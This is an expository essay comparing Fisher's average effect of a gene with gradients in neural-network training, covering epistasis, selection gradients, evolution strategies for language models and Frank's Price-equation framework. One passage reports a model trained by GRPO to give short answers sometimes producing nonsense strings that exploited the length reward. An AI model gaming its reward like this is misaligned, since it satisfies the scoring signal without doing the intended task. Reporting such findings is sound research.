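# Parameter gradients and the average effects of genes: how credit is averaged over context, and what the averaging hides

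## What an average effect is, and what a gradient is

In population genetics, the average effect of a gene measures how much the gene raises or lowers a trait, averaged across the combinations of other genes in which it occurs. Ronald Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist, introduced it in 1930 as part of a mathematical account of natural selection. In machine learning, the gradient is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable quantity, or parameter, in a model. Each number gives the rate at which the model's error would change if that parameter moved slightly and the others stayed fixed. Selection changes how common genes are and training changes parameters, and both can build something intricate out of many small changes. An average effect and each number in a gradient both condense many different circumstances into one figure. Biologists have long disputed whether this loses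 anything important, and a similar dispute has arisen more recently about neural networks.

### Genes and their backgrounds

A locus is a position on a chromosome, and alleles are the alternative versions of the gene found there. Most animals are diploid, meaning they carry two copies of each chromosome and so two alleles at each locus. An animal is homozygous at a locus if its two alleles match and heterozygous if they differ. Bacteria and other haploid organisms carry one copy, which makes the calculations simpler. An allele's genetic background is the rest of the genome. An organism's fitness is its contribution to the next generation, roughly its number of surviving offspring.

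Many alleles have different effects in different genetic backgrounds. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* calls any such dependence epistasis. William Bateson originally used the term more narrowly, for one mutation masking the effect of another. In sign epistasis, the severe form, a mutation that helps in one background does harm in another. *Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications* describes such reversals as common.

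In a complete set of combinations of n mutations, each mutation occurs in 2^(n−1) backgrounds, so with ten mutations each one has 512 separate effects. *Pervasive epistasis exposes intramolecular networks in adaptive enzyme evolution* collected 3,936 such effects from enzymes. Researchers had picked most of the mutations because they improved the enzyme, yet only 52% of the measured effects were positive; 30% were neutral and 18% negative. Some of that spread probably reflects differences between the mutations and between the substances the enzymes acted on, so the percentages don't measure epistasis directly.

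Sexual reproduction keeps changing the genetic backgrounds in which alleles occur. When a parent makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, a process called recombination, so the offspring receives a mixture of what the parent inherited from its own two parents. Recombination tends to reduce linkage disequilibrium, the tendency of particular alleles at different loci to occur together more or less often than expected by chance. *Exact Distribution of Linkage Disequilibrium in the Presence of Mutation* gives the usual measure, D = p(AB) − p(A)p(B), where p(AB) is the frequency of chromosomes that carry both A and B. If A has a frequency of 50% and B has a frequency of 25%, they would occur together on 12.5% of chromosomes by chance. If they actually occur together on 20%, D is 0.075.

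*Synthetic Associations Created by Rare Variants Do Not Explain Most GWAS Results* notes that recombination may need several generations to noticeably reduce such an association. Where the association is strong, genes do not behave as separate units in reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) notes that some biologists therefore wanted models that track whole genomes instead of single alleles.

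### Average excess and average effect

Fisher insisted on distinguishing two measures of what a gene does. *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* (Lee and Chow, 2013) quotes his wording for both. Using human height as his example, he divided the population into two groups by which of two alleles people carry, with half the heterozygotes in each group. The average excess is the difference in mean height between the groups, so it also reflects any other differences between them that affect height.

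The average effect is the change in mean height that would follow if a small proportion of one allele were swapped for the other while the environment and the mating system stayed as they were. Fisher (1941), in *Average Excess and Average Effect of a Gene Substitution*, pictured an experimenter bringing the swap about, "as it might be by mutation". The same paper gave the definition that textbooks now use, which is a regression coefficient. For a haploid organism, in the notation of Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, the fitness of an individual is

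w = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ + ε

where each x is 1 if the individual carries a given allele at that locus and 0 if it does not, and ε is whatever the formula fails to capture. (In diploids x counts copies, so it can be 0, 1 or 2.) Least squares picks the values of b that make the squared errors as small as possible over the population as it stands, with common genotypes weighing more than rare ones. The average effect at locus 1 is b₁. It is a partial regression coefficient, meaning the slope of fitness on the count of one allele when the counts at all the other loci stay the same.

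The distinction matters because an allele with no function can still have an average excess. Suppose allele C adds 0.1 to fitness and allele M, at a neighbouring locus, does nothing. Both have a frequency of 50%, but 90% of M's carriers also carry C, against 10% of the individuals without M. M's carriers are then fitter than the rest by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08, which is M's average excess. A regression on both loci gives C a slope of 0.1 and M a slope of zero. But the regression can correct only for the loci it contains, and if carriers of an allele also tend to live in better conditions, the allele's slope will include that advantage too.

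The two measures answer to different stages of selection. Falconer (1985), in *A note on Fisher's 'average effect' and 'average excess'*, sets this out for a single locus. Selection first makes the parents of the next generation differ in allele frequency from the population they came from, by an amount proportional to the average excess. The new frequency then shifts the mean of the trait, by an amount proportional to the average effect. (Fisher needed both for his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which concerns the part of the change in mean fitness due to allele frequencies alone.)

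With random mating, the average excess equals the average effect, which is one reason people confuse them. With inbreeding, average excess = average effect × (1 + F), where F runs from 0 for random mating to 1 for complete inbreeding. In a completely inbred population everyone is homozygous, so comparing carriers with non-carriers always means comparing two copies with none, and the excess is twice the effect. Falconer also found that swapping alleles at random does not always reproduce the regression slope, and Lee and Chow later traced the mismatch to how one weights the swaps.

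### One allele in three populations

Suppose a haploid organism has two loci, one carrying a or A and the other carrying b or B, and the four genotypes have fitnesses of 1.0 for ab, 1.2 for Ab, 1.0 for aB and 0.8 for AB. Replacing a with A raises fitness by 0.2 when the other locus carries b but lowers it by 0.2 when the other locus carries B, which is a simple case of sign epistasis. We assume no linkage disequilibrium, so B is as common among carriers of A as it is in the whole population.

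If B has frequency q, a fraction 1 − q of A's carriers gain 0.2 and a fraction q lose 0.2, so the average effect of A is 0.2(1 − q) − 0.2q = 0.2 − 0.4q.

| Frequency of B | Mean fitness with A | Mean fitness with a | Average effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

Selection makes A more common in the top row, leaves its frequency unchanged in the middle row and makes it rarer in the bottom row. If A starts at 50% in the top row, mean fitness is 1.05 and A reaches 0.5 × 1.1/1.05, or about 52.4%, after one generation. A has the same effect in each kind of individual in all three populations, and only the mix of individuals it occurs in differs.

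An allele's genetic background also changes as selection acts. Allele B is neutral beside a and lowers fitness by 0.4 beside A, so its own average effect is −0.4 times the frequency of A. If both alleles start at 50%, A has an average effect of zero and holds its frequency, while B drops to 45%. The formula then gives A an average effect of +0.02, and A begins to spread. (The formula ignores the small linkage disequilibrium that selection creates here.) A zero average effect in one generation therefore doesn't reliably predict what happens to the allele over fifty generations.

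Geneticists call the part of the variance that the average effects account for the additive variance. In the 50:50 population, the variance in fitness is 0.02, and the average effects account for 0.01 of it, all through B. A contributes nothing to the additive variance, even though it changes the fitness of every individual that carries it. If B becomes rare, at 5%, while A stays at 50%, almost every A sits beside b, where it adds 0.2, and the average effects account for about 84% of the variance. The interaction between the loci is as strong as before, but it is harder to detect because few individuals carry B.

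Animal breeders deal with this problem in pigs and poultry, where companies select within purebred lines but sell the crosses between them. *Predicting the purebred-crossbred genetic correlation from the genetic variance components* (Duenk, Bijma and colleagues, 2021) considers a diploid animal with this sort of interaction between two loci and derives an average effect of a − (1 − 2p)ε. Here a is the allele's effect apart from the interaction, ε is the strength of the interaction, and p is the frequency of the partner allele. The average effect does not depend on the allele's own frequency. Setting a to zero and ε to −0.2 gives back 0.2 − 0.4p. In this model the average effect in a cross is the mean of the effects in the two parental lines, so an allele with an average effect of +0.1 in one line and −0.1 in the other has an average effect of zero in the crossbred animals.

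*Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance* (Monnahan and Kelly, 2015) gives one of the more direct answers to how much this matters in real populations. Monnahan and Kelly took yellow monkeyflowers from a single population in Oregon and bred plants that differed at chosen pairs of loci affecting the flowers, in an otherwise uniform genetic background. For 11 pairs, they measured all nine diploid genotypes, then calculated what the variance would be at different allele frequencies. Interactions between loci were abundant. Most of the genetic variance was still likely to be additive, but the average effects that produced it depended heavily on the genetic background. The evidence comes from one population in a greenhouse, at loci found through their effect on flower width, and the findings may not hold for other traits.

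Simulated breeding populations also support this. In *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, epistatic gene action generated almost half of the variation in total genetic value, but a statistical analysis would label only 5% of the genetic variance as epistatic. Additive variance can therefore be large even when genes interact a great deal. We can use it to predict how a population will respond to selection in the short run, but we can learn rather little from it about how the genes work.

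### Weights, loss and slopes

A neural network computes an output from an input through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The weights are the adjustable numbers in those steps, mostly multipliers, and a large model has billions of them. A training example is an input together with the output the model should give. For a language model, it might be a passage of text and the word that comes next. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. Lower loss is better, whereas higher fitness is better, so the signs flip when comparing the two.

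The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Each slope is a partial derivative, the rate at which the loss changes when one weight moves slightly and all the others keep their current values. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step, proportional to its slope, in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the slopes at the new weights and repeats. Using the whole training set for each step would be slow, so engineers usually average the slopes over a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch.

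A model with two weights, u and v, illustrates the gradient. The model multiplies an input x by both weights, so its output is uvx, and its loss is the squared difference between the output and a target t. The slope of the loss with respect to u is 2vx(uvx − t), and the slope with respect to v is 2ux(uvx − t). If u = 0.5, v = 1, and the input and target are both 1, the output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The gradient is (−1, −0.5), so raising either weight slightly would lower the loss. Subtracting a tenth of the gradient from the weights changes u to 0.6 and v to 1.05, which lowers the loss to about 0.14.

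Suppose instead that v had been −1. With u still at 0.5 and the same training example, the slope for u is +3, so gradient descent would decrease u rather than increase it. The weight u corresponds to allele A, and v to its background.

The gradient is averaged over the examples in the minibatch. If v is 1 again and the minibatch gains a second example, with an input of −1 and a target of 0, the slope for u is +1 on the new example and −1 on the original. The mean is zero, so u does not change, although either example alone would move it.

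### Whether the two measures do the same job

An average effect is a partial slope of fitness on an allele, and a gradient is similarly made of partial slopes of loss on weights. But they average over different things. A population contains many backgrounds at once, and the average effect of A is an average over those backgrounds. In the two-weight model, v has one value at a time, and the gradient is a mean over training examples.

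We don't yet know whether a weight's gradient is related to the weight as an average effect is related to its allele. If it is, or if some kinds of training make it so, does the average hide interactions that determine what training produces, as the middle row of the table hides an allele's effect on every one of its carriers?

Writers on selection and learning take four main views. Frank holds that natural selection and gradient learning are fundamentally the same calculation, in which each gene or parameter changes according to its partial effect on success, with the rest of the system treated as fixed. Critics of gene-centred accounts of evolution object that an average over contexts can record what selection did without explaining it, because the causes lie in the particular combinations being averaged. A third view is that an ordinary training run is closer to asexual inheritance, because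 a single set of weights passes whole from step to step and nothing reshuffles its parts into new combinations. A fourth view is that when combinations do vary, through sex in organisms or deliberate random disturbance in training, averaging favours parts that work tolerably with many partners over parts that work very well with one.

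## What a gradient is averaged over

Fisher's average effect is a mean over the genetic backgrounds in a population. Whether a weight's gradient is the same kind of measure depends on what the training method averages it over. Nearly all methods average over training examples, and most also average over recent training steps. Only a few average over different settings of the other weights, which corresponds to Fisher's averaging over different settings of the other genes.

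### Examples, steps and other weights

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, runs the model forward on an example and then works backwards through the arithmetic to find the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. It uses only the current weights, so a larger minibatch averages the gradient over more examples but not over other settings of the weights. Similarly, a plant breeder who grew a single genotype in many fields would average over soil and weather but learn nothing about how a gene performs in other genomes.

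Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, says that sampling a batch turns gradient descent into a "quasi-population method", because the batch average estimates the slope for a wider sample. That is a fair description of the examples, but the gradient for every example in the batch is computed at the same weights.

Momentum adds an average over time, because the optimiser follows a running average of gradients in which older ones count for less. With the common setting of 0.9, each gradient's influence shrinks by a tenth at every step, so about half the total comes from the last seven steps. Adam, a very widely used optimiser, also keeps a running average of each weight's squared slope and divides the weight's step by the square root of that average. This gives weights with small but steady slopes larger steps than they would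 otherwise get.

Averaging over time includes other settings of the weights, since the weights change between steps. In the last section's two-weight example, the slope for u was −1 at the starting point and is about −0.78 after the first update, so their equal-weighted average is −0.89, which is not the slope at either point. Frank therefore places Adam between purely local methods and methods that use a population. But the settings all lie along one path, usually close together, and the average includes no settings the run did not visit. If v stays positive throughout training, averaging over steps can't show that the slope for u changes sign when v is negative.

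Averaging over the other weights directly requires running the model at several settings of them. Evolution strategies do this by adding random noise to all the weights at once, and dropout does something similar by switching off random parts of the network during training.

### The slope across a population of weight settings

Suppose there are many copies of a network, each with slightly different weights. Let θ be the list of weights in one copy and U(θ) its performance, where higher is better. The copies have mean weights m and a covariance matrix P, a table with the variance of each weight on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of weights elsewhere. Regressing performance on the weights, as Fisher regressed fitness on allele counts, gives the slopes

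b = P⁻¹ Cov(θ, U)

Multiplying by the inverse of P removes the part of each covariance that comes from correlated weights, so the entries of b are partial slopes, as average effects are.

If the weights are normally distributed, b is also an averaged gradient. We can show this by calculating, in two ways, how the mean performance of all the copies, Ū, changes when the whole population shifts slightly, so that m changes and P stays the same.

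One way to find how the average of U changes with m is to keep each possible weight setting θ fixed and change how common it is. For a normal distribution with mean m, covariance P and density p, the gradient of p with respect to m is P⁻¹(θ − m)p. Multiplying this by U and integrating over θ gives P⁻¹ E[(θ − m)U], where E is the average over copies. This equals P⁻¹ Cov(θ, U).

The other way is to move the copies themselves. Write each copy as θ = m + z, where z is its deviation from the mean. Shifting m moves every copy by the same amount, so the change in mean performance is the average of the copies' own gradients, E[∇U(θ)]. Both calculations describe the same shift, so

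P⁻¹ Cov(θ, U) = ∇Ū(m) = E[∇U(θ)]

The first and last terms are equal by Stein's lemma. With enough copies, scoring them and fitting a regression therefore gives the same answer as running backpropagation in every copy and averaging the gradients. As the copies become more alike, their gradients approach the gradient at m. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters*, more generally describes a regression coefficient as a kind of generalised derivative.

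The result depends on the weights being normally distributed. *Stat 8931 Aster Models Lecture Slides Deck 5* states the same condition for the matching theorem in evolutionary biology. Suppose a model has one weight, its performance is the cube of that weight, and the weight is 1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half. The regression slope of performance on the weight is 1, but the gradient is 3 in every copy. If the weight had a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, the regression slope and the average gradient would both be 3.

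The last term also holds only if performance is smooth. If a copy scores 1 when its weight is above zero and 0 otherwise, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, yet mean performance still rises as the population shifts upward. For a normal population centred on zero with standard deviation s, the slope of mean performance is about 0.4/s, and the regression gives the same value. This matters for language models scored on whether their answers are right, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves every answer unchanged.

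### The selection gradient

Evolutionary biologists have used this calculation for traits since Russell Lande's work in the 1970s. Lande's 1979 equation gives the change in a population's mean traits as G∇ln W̄, where W̄ is mean fitness and G is the matrix of the traits' genetic variances and covariances. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls it "literally gradient ascent". The logarithm comes from using relative fitness, which is fitness divided by the population mean. Dividing both sides of the identity above by Ū turns ∇Ū into ∇ln Ū. The derivation assumes that an individual's fitness depends on its own traits and not on those of the rest of the population.

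*The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) turned this into a method for field studies. It separated selection, which changes the mix of traits within a generation regardless of their genetic basis, from the evolutionary response, which depends on genetic variation. To measure selection, biologists regress relative fitness on all the traits together. The partial slopes, usually written β, are the selection gradient, and the response is Gβ. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, credits the paper with starting a "cottage industry" of field studies.

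One of Lande and Arnold's examples shows what the partial slopes add. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, goes through the figures for 94 stink bugs (pentatomids) collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm that killed 55 of them. The survivors' thoraxes were on average 0.06 standard deviations smaller than those of the whole sample, but the selection gradient for thorax size was strongly positive, at 0.58.

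The difference comes mainly from the wings. Bugs with a large thorax tended to have large wings (correlation 0.71), and the gradient for wing size was −0.74, so wing size contributes 0.71 × −0.74, or about −0.53, to the total for the thorax. Two other body measurements contribute another −0.12, so the four parts almost cancel. An unmeasured trait that affects survival could still distort the regression slopes.

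### Where interactions affect the average

The averaged gradient can differ from the gradient at the population's mean, and a Taylor series shows when. For a copy with deviations z from the mean, the slope for weight i is

gᵢ + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼzⱼ + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖzⱼzₖ + …

Here gᵢ is the slope at the mean. Hᵢⱼ, an entry of the Hessian, measures how the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes. Tᵢⱼₖ, a third derivative, measures how that interaction changes as weight k changes.

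The deviations average to zero, so the Hessian term disappears when we average over copies. A pairwise interaction may give two copies opposite slopes for the same weight, but it doesn't move the mean slope away from gᵢ. The first difference between the mean slope and gᵢ comes from the third-order term, which averages to ½ Σⱼₖ TᵢⱼₖPⱼₖ. This term grows with the variance of the population and is zero if performance is a quadratic function of the weights.

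The two-locus example in the last section behaves the same way. Its four fitnesses fit the formula 1 + 0.2x − 0.4xy, where x is 1 if the individual carries A and 0 if not, and y is defined likewise for B. The average effect of A was 0.2 − 0.4q, where q is the frequency of B. That is also the slope for x at y = q, as if one organism carried a fraction q of allele B. No such organism exists, but a weight can take any value, so gradient descent can compute a slope at such an intermediate point. If interactions are only pairwise, a single setting of the weights gives the same slopes as a normally distributed population centred on it.

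A third-order interaction gives a different result. Suppose performance is U = xy², where x and y are two weights. The slope is y² for x and 2xy for y. Both are zero at y = 0, so gradient descent starting there never moves. But in a population where y has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the average slope for x is the variance of y, which is 0.25.

Let four copies have the four combinations of x = 1 or −1 and y = 0.5 or −0.5. The two with x = 1 score 0.25 and the two with x = −1 score −0.25, so performance rises by 0.25 for each unit of x. The population therefore moves towards larger x, although the slope at its centre is zero. If U were xy instead, the copies with x = 1 would score 0.5 and −0.5, and the averaged slope would be zero, the same as at the centre.

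Averaging can also reverse the sign of a slope. In the two-weight model with u = 0.5, v = 1 and an input and target of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to u was −1. If v instead varies between copies with mean 1 and standard deviation s, independently of u, the averaged slope is −1 + s². At s = 0.5 it is −0.75. When s exceeds 1 it is positive, so u would fall in the population, whereas ordinary gradient descent at v = 1 would raise it.

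### How evolution strategies estimate the slope

In evolution strategies, each training step starts from one set of weights, the parent. The program makes N copies, adds independent random noise of standard deviation σ to every weight in each copy, and scores the copies on the task. It then moves the parent by an average of the noise vectors, weighted by the scores.

With independent noise of equal size, P is σ² times the identity matrix, and the regression formula reduces to (1/σ) E[εU], where ε is the noise before scaling by σ. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the corresponding estimate from a finite number of copies and show that its expected value equals the gradient of mean performance. Programmers usually subtract the mean score and divide by the standard deviation, which changes the length of the step but barely changes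 its expected direction.

Independence also makes the regression feasible. An ordinary multiple regression on seven billion weights would need more than seven billion copies to have a unique solution. But when no two weights vary together, the plain slope for each weight equals its partial slope, so the average excess and the average effect coincide. Sexual populations move towards independence as recombination breaks up associations between loci. Evolution strategies start every step with independence because they draw new noise each time, so chance associations don't carry over.

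With few copies, though, the independence holds only on average. Across 30 copies, the noise in two unrelated weights will typically have a correlation of about 0.18, positive or negative. A weight that does nothing will therefore move if its noise happened to be high in the copies that scored well. The neutral allele M in the last section had an average excess for a similar reason, but its association with C would persist in the next generation.

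Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of this effect in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. In a model with d weights and N copies, the part of the update unrelated to the gradient is at least √((d − 1)/N) times as long as the useful part. With seven billion weights and 30 copies, the ratio is about 15,000. Over successive steps, the useful parts add up while the random parts partly cancel, but even if the gradient kept the same direction for 500 steps, the random movement would be nearly 700 times as large as the useful movement.

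Some versions give up full independence to save memory. Independent noise for a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes nearly 17 million random numbers per copy. *EGGROLL*, which *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced, can instead draw one number per row and one per column and multiply them, which takes 8,192. Any two entries of the resulting matrix are uncorrelated, but four entries at the corners of a rectangle are not independent, because if three are positive, the fourth must be too. In genetic terms, pairwise linkage disequilibrium is zero, but some larger combinations occur more often than they would by chance.

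Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, showed that the average update is still exactly the gradient if performance is quadratic in the weights. Otherwise it contains an extra third-order term, in which an interaction among the weights at three corners of a rectangle affects the update to the fourth. They constructed a case in which the average update pushes the weights away from the best setting nearby. Using two such products instead of one restored stability. But that case involves a 2 × 2 matrix and very large noise, and correcting for the extra term was not worthwhile in the language-model runs they tried. The extra random error was also tiny for wide matrices, under 0.1% at a width of 4,096.

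### Language models trained this way

Earlier work with evolution strategies used 10,000 or more copies on networks of a few million weights at most, and most researchers assumed that far larger networks could not be trained this way. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted all the weights of seven existing language models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each, using 30 copies per step. Their main task was Countdown, in which a model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. Each copy always chose its most probable next word, so differences in score came only from differences in the weights.

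They compared the method with PPO and GRPO, two forms of reinforcement learning that sample answers from the model, score them, and use backpropagation to make the better answers more likely. Each method was allowed the same number of training evaluations. The table gives percent accuracy on Countdown for four of the seven models, using the better of two settings for GRPO.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
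|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Across all seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, against 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. Evolution strategies used the same settings for every model, while the reinforcement learning runs had settings tuned for each one, so the comparison did not favour evolution strategies. However, the comparison covers only one narrow task.

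Qiu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight model to give shorter answers, rewarding it only for length. When trained using GRPO with a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, it sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, which scored well. When trained using evolution strategies, it did not, even without the penalty. The researchers' main explanation is that evolution strategies reward the average performance of many nearby weight settings, and when one setting exploits the reward, the settings around it rarely score well. They add that reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every word, which raises the chance of finding an output that exploits the reward. The experiment did not separate the two explanations.

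Dailey and colleagues showed that the method doesn't work by finding a good copy and moving towards it, which would seem to need far more than 30 copies. They trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles, using 800 problems for each task. Early on, some copies beat the parent. Later, all 30 were worse than the parent for long stretches, but the parent kept improving. The same thing happened in a 60,000-weight image classifier trained from scratch.

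Their explanation is that a partly trained model sits in a region where moving in almost any random direction lowers its score. In their quadratic model, the copies score lower than the parent by an average of (σ²/2) tr(Q), where Q is the negative Hessian and tr(Q) is the sum of its diagonal entries. With billions of weights, the noise vectors have almost exactly the same length, so the copies tend to lose similar amounts. Subtracting the mean score removes this shared loss and leaves the differences between directions. To check this, they scored the model at several distances along each of 300 random directions. The rankings of the directions at short and long distances were mostly positively correlated, even where every copy at the long distance scored worse than the parent.

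Reducing the noise scale σ produced more copies that beat the parent but made training much slower. Accuracy on a fixed set of problems jumps up and down as the weights change, and when σ is small these jumps obscure the slope. Larger σ gives a clearer signal until curvature interferes, through a term proportional to σ² tr(Q²). The trace tr(Q²) is the sum of the squares of all the entries of Q, including the interactions between pairs of weights. These interactions leave the average slope unchanged but make it harder to estimate, because they make the copies' scores vary for reasons unrelated to any single weight.

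In a further test, Dailey and colleagues discarded the weighted average and moved the parent a short way towards the best of the 30 copies. The model improved, but less than with the usual update, so the scores of the other 29 copies also contain useful information. These results do not show whether the averaged gradient differs from the gradient at the parent, because the two are identical in a quadratic model and the researchers could not directly measure the reward gradient in the language models.

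Thirty copies may suffice only for adjusting a model that already works. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* found that pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, needed large populations. For adjusting existing models, more recent work has mostly reduced the computation the method needs. The usual approach evaluates each noise vector twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi instead evaluated each vector once and compared its score with the other copies' scores. Across 14 settings with models of up to 14 billion weights, 11 runs did significantly better than EGGROLL in the same training time and none did significantly worse.

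The advantage of evolution strategies over reinforcement learning is less consistent than the Countdown results suggest. Ba and colleagues trained four models on mathematics problems with matched amounts of computation, using 32 noise vectors for evolution strategies and eight answers per question for GRPO. GRPO gave larger average gains when a model had one attempt at a question. Evolution strategies did better on the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts. After training on the easier problems, GRPO models fell below the original model on both of these measures in 15 of 18 comparisons. Ba and colleagues report that *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reached the same conclusion in a similar comparison, using models that others had trained by reinforcement learning.

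Researchers also disagree about whether so much random movement damages what a model already knows. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) claims that it does. Ba and colleagues found that abilities outside the training task mostly survived under suitable settings, and they attribute the earlier result to overfitting on small training sets. They also found that keeping only the larger weight changes preserved the gains on the task, which suggests that most of the movement neither helped nor hurt much.

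## The case that selection and gradient learning are one calculation

Evolution strategies and backpropagation find slopes in different ways, but Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that both methods and natural selection are versions of one calculation. He starts from the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. The equation splits the change in a trait's average value in a population into a part due to some members leaving more descendants than others and a part due to descendants differing from their ancestors.

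### The Price equation as a product rule

Suppose a population contains several types. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population and has a value θᵢ, which might be a body length or the setting of one weight in a network. Some time later the share is q′ᵢ and the value is θ′ᵢ. For a single type, adding and subtracting q′θ gives

q′θ′ − qθ = (q′ − q)θ + q′(θ′ − θ)

The mean value θ̄ is the sum of qᵢθᵢ over all types, so adding up this line for every type gives the change in the mean. With Δ standing for "change in",

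Δθ̄ = Σ Δqᵢθᵢ + Σ q′ᵢΔθᵢ

This is the product rule from calculus, extended to changes of any size. The usual rule drops the product of the two changes, which is negligible when both are tiny. Here the last sum includes that product because it uses the new shares.

The Price equation always balances because of how it assigns descendants to types. Frank (2017), in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, defines q′ᵢ as the share of the new population that descends from type i, whatever those descendants are like. In one of his examples, the types are mothers grouped by how they travel. The children of train travellers count under "train" even if they all drive, and their driving appears as a change in that type's value.

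Dividing a type's new share by its old share gives its relative fitness, wᵢ = q′ᵢ/qᵢ. The average relative fitness is always 1, because the new shares add up to 1. Since Δqᵢ = qᵢ(wᵢ − 1), the sum of Δqᵢθᵢ is the average of wθ minus the average of θ, which is the covariance of fitness and value. The equation then takes the form that biologists usually write:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Biologists call the covariance the selection term. E(wΔθ), the average change between ancestors and descendants, weighted by fitness, is the transmission term.

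If three equally common variants have values 1, 2 and 3 and relative fitnesses 0.5, 1 and 1.5, selection changes their shares to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the mean value rises from 2 to 2⅓. If every copy keeps its ancestor's value, the transmission term is zero and the covariance between fitness and value, 1/3, is the whole change. If copies of the third variant instead have a value 0.2 lower than their ancestor's, the transmission term is that variant's new share, 1/2, times −0.2, or −0.1, and the mean rises by only about 0.23.

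### From covariance to force and metric

The next step in Frank's 2025 paper is to regress fitness on value. The least-squares slope f is the covariance of fitness and value divided by the variance of the value, so

Cov(w, θ) = f × Var(θ)

In the example the variance is 2/3 and the slope is 0.5, so their product is 1/3, as before. The three points lie exactly on a line, but the formula is exact even when they don't. If the fitnesses were 0.5, 2 and 0.5, the slope would be zero and the mean would stay at 2, even though the middle variant's share doubled. That whole pattern would be in the regression's residuals, which have no covariance with the value.

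With several parameters, the selection term becomes Mf, where f is the list of partial regression slopes and M is the covariance matrix of the parameters. This is the last section's formula for the slopes across a population, b = P⁻¹Cov(θ, U), after multiplying both sides by P and replacing performance with fitness. Frank calls f the force, because it points towards better performance, and M the metric, a term from geometry for a rule that measures distances. M makes the population move further in directions where it varies more, and it makes selection on one trait also change any trait correlated with it, as with the stink bugs' wings and thoraxes.

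He writes the transmission term as a bias, b = Cβ + γ. (This b is not the list of regression slopes that had the same letter earlier.) γ is the average change between ancestors and descendants, C is the covariance matrix of those changes, and β is the slope of fitness on them. In the example where the third variant's copies come out 0.2 lower, γ is about −0.067. The other −0.033 of the transmission term arises because the loss falls on the fittest variant. Adding a noise term ξ, with a mean of zero, gives what Frank calls the force-metric-bias law:

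Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ

### When the population narrows to one point

The argument so far assumes a population, whereas most machine learning adjusts a single list of weights. Frank connects the two by taking a limit in which the variants get closer and closer to their mean and the regression slopes approach the gradient at that mean.

The table shows this for three equally common variants with values 2 − d, 2 and 2 + d. A variant's performance is the cube of its value, and its relative fitness is its performance divided by the average performance.

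| Spacing d | Slope of relative fitness | Variance | Change in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.083 | 0.667 | 0.722 |
| 0.1 | 1.494 | 0.00667 | 0.00996 |
| 0.01 | 1.500 | 0.0000667 | 0.0001 |

The slope approaches 1.5, the derivative of the logarithm of performance at 2. But the variance approaches zero in the same limit, and so does the change in the mean, because a population without variation cannot respond to selection.

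Frank answers that other measures of curvature replace the covariance matrix here. Calculating the new mean requires only the totals in the law, not the individual shares behind them, so anyone can get M and f by some other method and use the same formula. The arithmetic is right, but the law no longer determines how far the weights move. An engineer who sets a learning rate of 0.1 has chosen M rather than derived it from a population.

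In natural selection, the population's variation sets M, and selection reduces that variation. If the three variants with values 1, 2 and 3 keep the same fitnesses for a second generation, their variance starts that generation at 0.556, down from 0.667, and the mean rises by 0.238 instead of 0.333. A fixed learning rate does not shrink in this way. Frank recognises that natural processes set the metric in biology while designers choose it in learning algorithms, and he treats that choice as a main way algorithms differ.

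### Gradient descent, Newton's method and Adam

For plain gradient descent, f is the gradient of performance, and M is the learning rate times the identity matrix, so every direction gets the same scaling. There is no bias term.

Newton's method sets M from the curvature of the performance surface. Near the current weights, a step Δθ changes performance by roughly f·Δθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ, where H is the Hessian. If the surface curves downwards in every direction, the step that maximises this expression is (−H)⁻¹f, so M = (−H)⁻¹. Suppose performance is −5x² − ½y² and both weights are 1, so the slopes are −10 and −1. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves x to 0 but y only to 0.9. Newton's method divides each slope by the size of the curvature in its direction, 10 and 1, and reaches the best point, (0, 0), in one step.

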